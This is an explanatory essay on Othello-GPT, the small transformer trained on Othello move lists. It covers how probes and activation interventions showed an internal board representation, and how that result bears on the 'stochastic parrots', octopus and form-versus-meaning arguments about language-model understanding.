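# Othello-GPT as evidence in the debate over whether language models understand

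## Othello-GPT and the question it was built to answer

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that continues lists of moves from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Emergent World Representations* as a test case for a dispute about language models, over whether a system that learns only by predicting what comes next in a sequence learns anything more than the statistics of that sequence. They concluded that this network did, because they found a record of the board in it although they had never shown it the board. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, calls the Othello studies perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models form models of the world.

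Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly by guessing the next word of a text, yet this training also enables them to write code and solve logic puzzles. One explanation is that they have absorbed surface statistics, a very large store of correlations among words that does not reflect the process that produced the text. Another is that good guessing requires some internal model of that process, and that training produces one. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from behaviour, because a large enough store of correlations could give much the same answers. Researchers can also look inside the network, but nobody can write down the process that generates English prose, so they do not know quite what to look for.

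A board game avoids this second problem because the process is a short set of rules and the "world" at any moment is the contents of 64 squares. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on records of chess games, found that it predicted legal moves well, and argued from those predictions that it was tracking the pieces. They did not study how the network did this internally. Li and colleagues later investigated that question using a simpler game, Othello.

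### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To the network, each token is an arbitrary symbol with an index number. Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. The only measure used in training is a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this penalty. Kenneth Li, first author on the Othello-GPT paper, describes this as a guess-the-next-word game in his 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*

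Each token in Othello-GPT is a move, named by its square, such as E3. A game is a "sentence" of up to 60 tokens.

### What makes a move legal

Two players play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, using discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs on the central squares, and Black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that, along at least one vertical, horizontal or diagonal line, the new disc and another of the same colour enclose an unbroken row of the opponent's discs. The player then turns over all the enclosed discs in every direction. Under the United States Othello Association's *Tournament Rules*, a player must move if they have a legal move and otherwise forfeits the turn. When neither player can move, the game ends and the player with more discs wins.

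Once placed, a disc stays on its square for the rest of the game, but its colour can change many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board.

Legality also depends only on the current position, as *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) notes. Someone who walked in halfway through a game would need to know only the board and whose turn it was. The list of moves contains enough information to work this out. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), by Freeborn, points out that the moves and the rules together determine exactly one board at each step. But the list does not display that board, so someone has to replay the game to get it.

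### The opening E3, D3

Two moves are enough to show the difficulty. In the diagram that Li and colleagues use, Black holds D4 and E5 at the start and White holds D5 and E4. (The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* start from the mirror image, with other legal first moves. Nothing turns on this.)

Black plays E3. White's disc on E4 is now between black discs on E3 and E5, so it turns black. White replies with D3, and Black's disc on D4, now between white discs on D3 and D5, turns white.

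| Moves so far | Black holds | White holds | Legal next moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | D4, E5 | D5, E4 | C5, D6, E3, F4 (Black) |
| E3 | D4, E3, E4, E5 | D5 | D3, F3, F5 (White) |
| E3, D3 | E3, E4, E5 | D3, D4, D5 | C2, C3, C4, C5, C6 (Black) |

D4 has changed colour, although no token in the sequence refers to it. The vocabulary has no tokens for the four central squares because players never place discs there. The change affects which moves are legal next. C4 is legal for Black only because D4 is now white. If D4 had stayed black, C4 would be illegal, and D2 and D6 would both be legal instead. A predictor that tracked which squares had been played, but not the colours of the discs, would therefore already be making mistakes at move three.

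After two moves of Othello, a model could look up the legal next moves, because there are only twelve possible two-move openings and a short table covers them all. The table becomes impractical as the game goes on, which is why Li and colleagues wanted a game with far too many possible sequences to memorise.

### What the network received

Othello-GPT is an 8-layer transformer, the type of network behind GPT models. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters (adjustable weights). In the original paper, its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each playable square. Later researchers mostly use a version with a 61st token, which Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes as a token for passing.

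Li and colleagues gave the network no rules, board or colours, and did not tell it that two players take turns. Its weights started out random, including those that represent individual tokens, so nothing marked B4 and C4 as neighbours. Anything the network learned about the geometry of the board had to come from which moves followed which.

The team trained Othello-GPT on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, so the data contained no strategy to learn and training did not favor good moves over bad ones. They also trained a version on recorded games between human players. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) contrast the synthetic-game model with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which trains to win and has the rules and the board built in.

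Learning to predict random moves can teach a network which moves are legal. After E3, D3, for example, Black's next move is equally likely to be any of five squares, and there is no way to predict which. The lowest average penalty comes from giving each of the five a probability of one fifth and every other square zero. The same reasoning applies at every point in every game, so the ideal predictor knows exactly which moves are legal and divides its probability evenly among them. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network learns this even distribution.

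Li and colleagues then tested the network on games not used in training. At each step they checked whether its most probable move was legal. After training on the synthetic games, 0.01% of these moves were illegal, or roughly one every 170 full games. Before training, 93.29% were illegal, so legal moves are hard to find by chance.

This measure is somewhat forgiving because it counts only the top choice. A network could score perfectly by predicting one legal move in each position, even if it predicted the others poorly. Still, memorization alone would not let it reliably find even one legal move in mid-game positions that were almost certainly absent from its training data.

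Li and colleagues tested the memory explanation directly. They built a second training set of 20 million games, leaving out every game that opens with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, and so excluding a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on this set still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time in the test. It had never seen any of the C5 sequences, so it cannot have produced the legal moves by recalling them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test is less decisive about memorised boards, since different orders of moves can lead to the same position, but they reply that the network never receives boards and so has none to memorise. That seems to me enough to rule out rote recall, but the network could still be using rules of thumb about which moves tend to be possible after which others, and these could be good enough to give legal moves without a full account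 of the position.

Shortcuts are worth taking seriously because a transformer cannot run the obvious program for this task, a loop that keeps a board in memory and updates it after every move. Nanda points out that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, far fewer than the moves in a long game, and must work out the position at every point in the move list in parallel. If Othello-GPT does compute the board, it does so in a way that a human programmer would not naturally choose.

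### Activations, probes and interventions

As the network processes a list of moves, each of its eight layers produces a list of 512 numbers, called activations, for each move. A list of 59 moves yields 472 such lists, and none of the numbers is labeled. If the network keeps any record of the board, it must be in these activations.

A probe is a separate, much smaller classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. For Othello-GPT, the property is whether a given square is black, white or empty. The researchers run the network on many games and store its activations. They know the true board at each point because an ordinary program can replay the moves, so they can train the probe to predict the board from the activations. Then they test the probe on games it has not seen. Othello-GPT does not change during this process and still receives only moves.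 A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe has a hidden layer and can do more calculation.

That extra power is also a drawback, because a strong enough probe might itself work out the board from traces of the move list. A probe that can tell empty squares from occupied ones has found very little, since whether a square is occupied follows from whether its token has appeared. Colour is harder to work out from the moves.

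An accurate probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds, which could be a by-product. Researchers test this with an intervention. They change the activations partway through the computation, keep the list of moves the same, and see whether the output changes as it should. Suppose that after the moves E3, D3, they alter the activations so that a probe now reads D4 as black. If the network relies on that information, C4 should become less probable and D2 and D6 more probable. If it doesn't, the predictions should stay roughly the same.

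### From a board to understanding

Li and colleagues report that both their probes and their interventions worked. People who cite the result in debates about chatbots usually have a longer argument in mind, which is roughly as follows.

1. Othello-GPT does not merely memorise the games it trained on.
2. It represents the board: its activations contain the state of the squares.
3. It uses that representation to predict moves.
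4. An internal representation of this kind is a world model.
5. Large language models, which also learn by predicting the next token, have world models too.
6. Having world models is a kind of understanding.

The authors claimed only the first four steps, and only for this network. They left models of natural language to future work. In his essay, Li compares the network to a crow that overhears games and starts calling out legal moves, and he writes that he and his co-authors make "no comment" on whether the crow understands. He is less careful elsewhere in the essay, concluding that "these language models" are developing world models, which is easy to mistake for a claim of step 5. Nanda takes the result as strong evidence that next-token predictors *can* form world models, but regards how often real language models do so as an open empirical question. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding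 in Large Language Models* (2025), by Beckmann and Queloz, addresses step 6, using Othello-GPT as a main example in an argument about understanding in language models.

Experiments on Othello-GPT can support or undermine the first three steps. Step 4 depends heavily on how strictly one defines "world model", and step 5 needs evidence from other networks. Two people could agree on every measurement made of Othello-GPT and still disagree about step 6, because they mean different things by "understanding".

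## Three sceptical claims about language models

Othello-GPT often comes up as an answer to people who call language models "stochastic parrots". Sceptics have made at least three separate claims under that heading, and the Othello experiments bear on them very unequally:

1. The surface-statistics claim: language models succeed by storing correlations among words, without modelling whatever produced the text.
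2. The parrot claim: a language model strings pieces of language together by probability, without reference to meaning.
3. The meaning claim: no system can learn meaning from text alone, however well it predicts the text.

One can consistently reject the surface-statistics claim and still hold the meaning claim. On some definitions of meaning, a network could model in detail how a text was produced without having any understanding of what the text means.

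### Surface statistics

The simplest way to store surface statistics is an n-gram model, a table of how often each word follows the few words before it. An n-gram model of Othello that used only the last five moves would often be wrong about which moves are legal, because the colour of a disc can depend on much earlier moves. Transformers use far more context, so they can store far more complicated correlations.

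Some of the early evidence for this claim came from tests of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller, describes two of them. Niven and Kao studied a test of argument comprehension on which BERT had done surprisingly well. When they added examples that negated one part of the originals, so that certain words no longer predicted the right answer, BERT's score fell to chance. McCoy and colleagues studied a task in which BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that it relied on word overlap between the two. This method fails on pairs like "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", which share all their words although neither follows from the other. On a test with many such pairs, BERT scored well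 below chance.

These results cover one model on two tasks, and the surface-statistics claim is about what networks do in practice. It can be true of one network but not another, or even of how a single network handles arguments but not how it handles grammar. Bender and Koller, for example, report that other researchers had found information about sentence structure inside BERT.

If a network relies only on surface statistics, then either its activations contain no real record of the process behind the text, or it makes no use of that record. To refute the claim, researchers would have to find such a record and show by intervention that the network's predictions depend on it. The moves determine the state of the Othello board, so a network that uses the board state is still, in a loose sense, using statistics of the moves. The claim is therefore only worth testing if "surface" excludes intermediate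 facts that no token mentions, such as the colour of the disc on D4.

### The stochastic parrot

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" (she is a different researcher from Melanie Mitchell). The paper is about whether language models can be too big, and most of it covers the problems with making them bigger. It reports an estimate that training one transformer, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It argues that text scraped from the internet overrepresents the views of people who already dominate online discussion, and that developers should collect only as much data as they can document.

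In the passage about parrots, Bender and colleagues explain why people mistake a language model's output for the words of someone who means them. When we read, we form a picture of the writer and of what the writer wants to convey, even when there is no writer. Bender and colleagues hold that a language model's text is "not grounded in communicative intent, any model of the world", or any idea of the reader's state of mind. They describe the model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by "probabilistic information about how they combine, but without any reference to meaning". They call such a system "a stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance.

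"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also describes what happens when people trust fluent text. In one of its examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.

The parrot sentence contains several claims about how language models work, and they need different evidence. Every language model uses probabilities, since "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings. Whether a model stitches together sequences it has observed depends on how long the sequences are. If they are long passages, then correct output on unfamiliar inputs, such as legal moves in the withheld C5 games, counts against the claim. If they can be single words, the claim is also true of nearly every human writer.

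The Othello result bears most directly on the phrase "any model of the world". In that passage, Bender and colleagues reason that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is a good reason to doubt that a model has intentions or a picture of its reader, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it represents the situation a text describes, since a system might work that out from the text without ever talking to anyone. A record of the world that the network uses in its predictions would therefore count against this part of the claim.

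"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues on principle that a language model's text "can't have been" grounded, but it also cites experiments in which models failed once researchers removed spurious cues from a test. It concludes that no actual language understanding was taking place. The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that the models relied on those cues in those tests.

Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, complains that the stochastic parrots paper should have been at least two papers, one on the ethics of AI and one on meaning, which is a fair account of why people argue past each other about it. The forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* accepts that the paper made a reasonable case about the models of its time, but objects that people still use the phrase "stochastic parrot" after others have refuted the particular claims in dispute. The Argument's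 *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out that the term described models fresh from next-token training, and that companies now train their chatbots a good deal further. Othello-GPT had no such further training, so in this respect it is closer than a current chatbot to the models the term described in 2021.

For the words "without any reference to meaning", the authors rely on the earlier argument by Bender and Koller.

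### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller claim that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". Everything turns on their definitions.

Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth or hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker uses language to achieve, for example to get someone to open a window. Intents are about something outside language, which can be abstract, like a bank account or an imaginary world. Meaning is a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that people can use *e* to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*.

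They define a second relation, *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, between expressions and their standing meanings. This is conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across all its uses. A listener starts from the standing meaning of the words and uses knowledge of the situation to guess what the speaker intends. For example, someone who hears "Never ask two China trips to the same party" has to work out that a "China trip" is a person just back from China. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces the distinction to the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice, where the two kinds are called linguistic meaning and speaker meaning.

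The argument is that both relations pair expressions with something that is not an expression, while the training data contain only expressions. The data therefore lack the signal a system would need to learn either relation, and more text of the same kind would not help.

A thought experiment illustrates this. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day O cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

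While A only wants to chat, O does well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B used to answer similar-looking messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. O fails, because a useful answer requires connecting the words to real things. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

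Bender and Koller add a more constrained case about programming. Suppose a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees a program's inputs paired with its outputs. If someone then asks it to run a program, it should fail, since the code contains no information about what running a program involves. Colleagues objected that code often includes unit tests, short checks that state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could learn the meaning of Java from such tests. They reply that the developer would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them, and that it would then have partial grounding, meaning some connection between the forms and something else.

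Unlike the surface-statistics claim, this claim is about what is possible in principle, and it places few limits on what a network may contain. Bender and Koller accept that language models learn grammatical structure and similarities between words, which they call a useful "reflection" of meaning. They also anticipate the objection that a network's internal representations are meanings. They reply that these representations are not standing meanings, because they lack interpretations, and are not communicative intents, because they would not enable a system to build the catapult. A successful probe would therefore do little to undermine their position.

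It is harder to say what evidence would count against Bender and Koller's claim. They predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, so lasting success on tasks like the bear emergency ought to count against them. But they also discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no paired examples. They write that if these systems came to match ones trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. If they can always reply that a task doesn't require understanding, no particular test puts their claim at much risk. Good advice about bears from a modern chatbot would not be a clean test either, because Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data link form to something beyond it.

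Their supporting arguments are weaker than the main one. They observe that children learn language through shared attention with other people, and that Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it. But a network may learn differently from children. They also say that an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep replying convincingly. Othello-GPT does not depend on recall, which shows that a system trained only on form need not memorise everything. This removes one reason to expect the octopus to fail, but it does not show that the octopus understands.

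In their section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, Potts, Icard and colleagues conclude that scepticism about future models may be premature. They find it far from obvious that such models could achieve understanding, but they know of no definitive reason why the models could not.

### What Merrill and colleagues proved

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalised the exchange about unit tests mathematically. A programmer who writes `assert x == 3` usually expects `x` to equal 3, so code contains hints about the values of expressions. They asked how much a learner with unlimited data could learn from such hints.

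In their model, an expression *e* has a value ⟦*e* | *κ*⟧ in a context *κ*, which is the text on either side of it. The learner cannot see values. It can only ask an "assertion oracle" whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It succeeds if there are two programs, *μ* and *δ*. The first, *μ*, turns each expression into a representation after a finite number of questions. The second, *δ*, has no access to the oracle and has to decide from two representations whether the expressions match:

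⟦*e* | *κ*⟧ = ⟦*e*′ | *κ*⟧ ⟺ *δ*(*μ*(*e*), *μ*(*e*′) | *κ*)

This has to hold in every context where both expressions are valid, and for every language in the class that the learner might face. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation and use it as their standard for whether a learner is capable of understanding.

Their first theorem is a positive result for strongly transparent languages, in which each expression has the same value wherever it is valid. Simple arithmetic is an example, since 2+6 is always 8. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first that does. That string's position in the order is the representation. The search stops at the same string for 2+6 and 4+4, so they get the same number, and *δ* only has to compare numbers.

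The second theorem is negative and concerns languages in which an expression's value can change with context. Each program in the example displays a number *n* and checks whether *n* is less than a hidden constant *M*. The possible languages differ only in *M*, which can be any whole number or infinity. The learner has to determine where this check is equivalent to "True". If *M* is infinite, the oracle always answers yes. The learner must stop querying the oracle at some point, say after trying values of *n* up to 1,000. It would have received the same answers if *M* were 1,001, so it builds the same representations in both cases. But at *n* = 2,000 the check is true in one language and false in the other, so *δ* must get one of them wrong.

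The proof is sound, but its relevance to language models depends on its assumptions. The difficulty arises because the learner must give perfect answers across infinitely many contexts from finite evidence. A human programmer who could see only the assertions, and never *M*, would fail in the same way. Merrill and colleagues note that if *n* has an upper limit, a learner can find what it needs in few questions by repeatedly halving the range. Their definition allows no errors, and values in their model depend only on the surrounding text, not on the state of the world. They say their proof does not cover natural languages, which they expect to be harder.

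Experiments cannot refute a theorem of this kind, but its assumptions may not fit a given case, and those behind the negative result do not fit Othello. There are finitely many legal games, so the construction with the hidden constant does not apply, and a network that represented every board correctly would not contradict the paper. The lists of moves contain no assertions, but two lists that lead to the same board with the same player to move have exactly the same legal continuations, which gives training a signal comparable to the one assertions would provide. The positive theorem is a problem for the meaning claim if that claim is taken to be that text cannot carry any information about values.

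### Which claim Li and colleagues tested

In the introduction to the Othello paper, Li and colleagues cite Bender and Koller for the philosophical case that training on sequences is inherently limiting, and Merrill and colleagues for the mathematical case. They say a "common theme" in such arguments is that good performance might come from memorising surface statistics. They cite the stochastic parrots paper only for a practical worry, that a model relying on spurious correlations may go wrong on unfamiliar data.

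The common theme fits these claims only loosely. Bender and Koller's main argument would apply equally to a system that predicted text perfectly and had memorised none of it, although they also discuss models that exploit accidental patterns in test data. Merrill and colleagues give their learner unlimited data and computing power, and memorisation plays no part in their proof. Of the three claims, Li and colleagues went on to test the one about surface statistics.

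"Surface statistics" and "without reference to meaning" set different standards. Getting beyond surface statistics requires modelling the process that produced the sequence, whereas getting at meaning, in Bender and Koller's main sense, requires recovering what someone intended. Othello-GPT could model the process behind the synthetic games perfectly without recovering any communicative intent, because nobody intended anything by the random moves. Whether its internal board is *about* Othello is a further question. The two standards are closer for ordinary English, because writers' intentions are part of the process that produces the text. A language model that captured that whole process would have to capture something about what people mean.

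### What the sceptics have said since

No direct reply to the Othello-GPT result by Bender or her co-authors has turned up, so their view of it has to be inferred from later statements, which show little change of position. In slides for a lecture in Toronto in November 2023, about a year after the Othello paper, Bender (2023) still held that large language models "only mimic language use, without understanding". *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), the co-authors' retrospective from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, focused on harms such as the exploitation of workers who filter hateful content. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, a summary of an interview with IEEE Spectrum, Bender meant the phrase to describe large language models that generate text, not all of AI, and did not intend it as an insult.

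In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Margaret Mitchell (2026) says the phrase "stochastic parrot" was meant more narrowly, to name the mistake of concluding that a model is intelligent because its language is fluent. On this reading, no finding about a network's internals could refute the phrase, because it describes an error in people's reasoning. Li and colleagues avoid this mistake by basing their case on activations and interventions. Their work is also the sort that Bender and colleagues called for in 2021, when they urged the field to focus less on high scores and more on how machines achieve them.

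## Evidence that the network represents the board and uses it

To show that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it, Li and colleagues had to rule out memorization, find the board in the network's activations, and show that its predictions depend on that representation. All three steps were needed because a network could predict legal moves without keeping track of the board, or keep track of it without using that information in its predictions.

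### Recall and look-up tables

A network trained without any games opening with C5 still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes the test games as an ordinary mixture, so roughly one in four would open with C5. Even if every illegal move came in those games, the error rate there would be only about 0.08%.

Yetman, a philosopher, uses this result to argue against the idea that language models are look-up tables. A look-up table stores an output for each input it contains and has none for any other input. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give 13 × 12. A table of games built from the restricted training set would have no entries for the C5 games, so Yetman concludes that the network was not using such a table.

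Li and colleagues acknowledge that some boards from the C5 games also occur in the training games, reached by other orders of moves. But a network that had stored the legal moves for each board would first have to work out the board from the moves played, which is the ability in dispute.

A looser kind of lookup table, which groups similar inputs and gives each group similar answers, is harder to rule out. It could handle an unfamiliar game by treating it like the most similar familiar ones. Yetman replies that the groups would themselves be learned representations of features of the input. That may be right, but the features could be facts about the list of moves, such as which squares the players had used recently, without the network representing the board at all. The C5 test can't settle this, because it measures only the network's output.

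### Decoding the board

Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations of each layer to classify every square as black, white or empty. They did the same for a network with random, untrained weights and for the network that learned from championship games. These were the lowest error rates across the eight layers:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
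| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

An error rate of 1.7% is about one wrong square per board. The probes on the untrained network, which had an error rate of about 26%, were probably detecting little more than the trace that random weights preserve of which moves have occurred. Averaged over a game, about half the squares hold discs, so a probe that could tell which squares were empty but had to guess the colour of every disc would also be wrong on about a quarter of the squares.

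The championship network chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time, more often than the other network, and its representation of the board was much harder to read. The comparison doesn't isolate a cause, because the championship network had far fewer games to learn from and had to predict the human players' strategy as well as which moves were legal.

Melanie Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* why she was at first unimpressed by these results. Even if the activations held only a compressed copy of the move list, a nonlinear probe might learn to compute the board itself from that list, because the probe, unlike Othello-GPT, is trained directly to get the board right.

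The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, whose random weights also preserve traces of the moves, so the probe cannot compute the board from just any encoding of them. Nanda adds that the probes did better on some layers than on others, which suggests that they had found something real in the trained network. But training might only have encoded the moves in a form that makes the board easier for a probe to compute. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as they gave the probe more hidden units, as one would expect if the probe was doing some of the computation itself.

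### Mine, yours and empty

The linear probes had failed because their labels classified discs as black or white. Nanda noticed that some neurons in Othello-GPT were active on every other move. One of them, in layer 5, responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was about to move, and to the opposite colours when White was. This makes sense if the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than its colour.

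A linear probe cannot recover a disc's colour from such a record. Let *s* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *s* × *t* = +1 and white when *s* × *t* = −1. A linear probe can only use a weighted sum of *s* and *t*, and no weighted sum separates black from white in all four cases. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, and Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes had learned to do so.

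Nanda trained a linear probe only on positions with Black to move. It was almost perfect on those, and it also worked fairly well on White's positions once he swapped black and white in its answers. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes on all positions with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". The best reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes that used colours and 61.8% for always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in a game. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer Othello-GPT and reached 99.5% with the same labels.

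The linear result largely answers the objection that the probe, rather than the network, works out the board. A weighted sum can't replay a game, so if it gives the right board in games the probe has never seen, the network must already have done the hard part of the computation. Mitchell changed her mind after this result, and writes that she and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed. She doesn't describe what they tried, so her report is weaker evidence than a published replication, but her initial doubt gives it some weight.

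The episode also shows that a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. Belinkov notes in his review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that researchers often interpret a low score that way. Here the network had the information, but the probe missed it because of how the board was labelled. According to Nanda, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had predicted beforehand that the nonlinear probe was doing computation on top of something linear, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original Othello paper, had thought that the representation was nonlinear.

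In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) again found linear probes to be 99% accurate and looked for structure in them. A full set of linear probes has 192 directions, three for each square. The team could recover these directions from one set of vectors for the squares, another for the three possible contents, and a shared map that binds the two. This took 56,582 numbers instead of 98,304. The network may therefore represent the board in a more organised way than as 64 separate entries, although the team built that structure into the probe.

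### Changing the board inside the network

A readable board could still be a by-product. To find out, Li and colleagues turned the training of the probe around. In training, the activations stay fixed and the probe's weights change until its answers match the board. In the intervention, the probe stays fixed and the activations change until the probe reports a board with one square altered. If *x* stands for the activations, *B*′ for the altered board and *L* for the gap between the probe's answer and *B*′, each small step is

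*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

where α sets the size of the step. They changed the activations only at the last move in the list, starting at a middle layer and repeating the change at every layer after it.

In the position after E3, D3, for example, turning D4 from white to black changes Black's legal moves from C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6 to C2, C3, C5, C6, D2 and D6, and the network's predictions should change to match. D2 and D6 become legal because Black could now enclose D3 or D5 between the new disc and the one on D4. No legal game reaches this altered board, because White would have two discs and White's first move always leaves White with at least three.

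To score an edit, the team takes the network's *N* most probable moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the altered board. They count the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Here *N* is 6. If the edit had no effect, the top six would be the five old moves and one other square. C4 would be illegal, and D2, D6 or both would be missing, for a total of two or four errors.

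Li and colleagues tested 1,000 cases with boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 with boards that it cannot. On the reachable boards, the network averaged 0.12 errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 for its unedited predictions. On the unreachable boards, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. Each illegal move in the top *N* takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. The network therefore made no errors in at least about 94% of the reachable cases and 97% of the unreachable ones.

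The unreachable boards are further evidence against look-up tables. Yetman bases the case against them on the C5 games and uses later interventions to show that the internal board has a causal role. If the network were a table of games, editing its activations might make it return the entry for another game. But no game leads to an unreachable board, so it would have no suitable entry to return. A table of boards compiled from the training games would have the same gap. The results don't exclude a large collection of small rules, such as "C4 is legal if D4 is theirs and E4 is mine", but these rules would still depend on a record of who owns each disc, however the network arrived at it.

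Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a much simpler edit. A linear probe for "D4 is mine" corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which is a list of 512 numbers, *v*. They added a multiple of that list to the activations at each layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*v*

After this edit, the network's predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without it. Lee and colleagues report errors close to zero even when they change several squares at once.

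### When a record counts as a representation

Yetman complains that machine learning researchers use the word "representation" so liberally that it covers almost anything between a network's input and its output. He discusses a stricter test that Harding proposed in 2023. Under this test, a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

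Information here means the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *R* is a record and *z* is the thing recorded, the information is

*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *R*)

where *H*(*z*) measures the uncertainty about *z* and *H*(*z* | *R*) measures what remains once *R* is known. If D4 is equally likely to be black or white, the uncertainty is one bit, and a record that always settles the question carries that one bit.

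Many things carry information of this kind. Smoke carries information about fire, and in Yetman's example a map of Toronto carries information about the ink its printers had available. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which uses Othello-GPT to illustrate probing, argues that if representing is a matter of carrying information, then nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. That conditional is easy to accept, but representing something must take more than carrying information about it, because the map doesn't represent the ink.

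Yetman keeps the information requirement and divides the use requirement into three parts. The system must be able to exploit the information, exploiting it must enable behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, and the record must belong to the mechanism that produces the behaviour. He claims that these conditions are jointly sufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary. In his view, the linear probes show that Othello-GPT has exploitable information about the board, and the edits along the probes' directions show that this information helps cause its moves.

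Yetman leaves out Harding's misrepresentation criterion. Harding included it on the grounds that accurate representations should explain success and inaccurate ones failure. Yetman objects that a map with only its highways right will work for a driver who stays on highways, while a perfect map will consistently mislead someone who lines it up with the compass the wrong way round. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also omits the criterion as redundant for its purposes. Yetman's examples show that inaccurate representations can lead to success and accurate ones to failure. They don't show that something could represent the board without being able to get it wrong. The possibility of error seems worth keeping as a test because it helps to distinguish a record of the board from something that merely varies with it.

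The interventions suggest that Othello-GPT can represent the board wrongly and mispredict legal moves as a result. In the position after E3, D3, the disc on D4 is white. When an edit successfully changes the network's record of D4 to black, the network gives little probability to C4, which is legal on the real board. The false record explains the mistake, but the experimenters made it false. A more convincing case would be an ordinary game in which the network predicts an illegal move and the probe shows a wrong board on which that move would be legal. The probes do get some squares wrong in ordinary games, but a wrong reading alone could be the probe's mistake rather than the network's.

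### Whether the network normally uses its board

An edit shows what the network does with altered activations, but the network may work differently without interference. Nanda was wary of the original interventions for this reason. They used gradient descent, which is powerful enough to push a network far from its usual way of working, so an edit might succeed through a pathway to the output that the network doesn't use in ordinary games.

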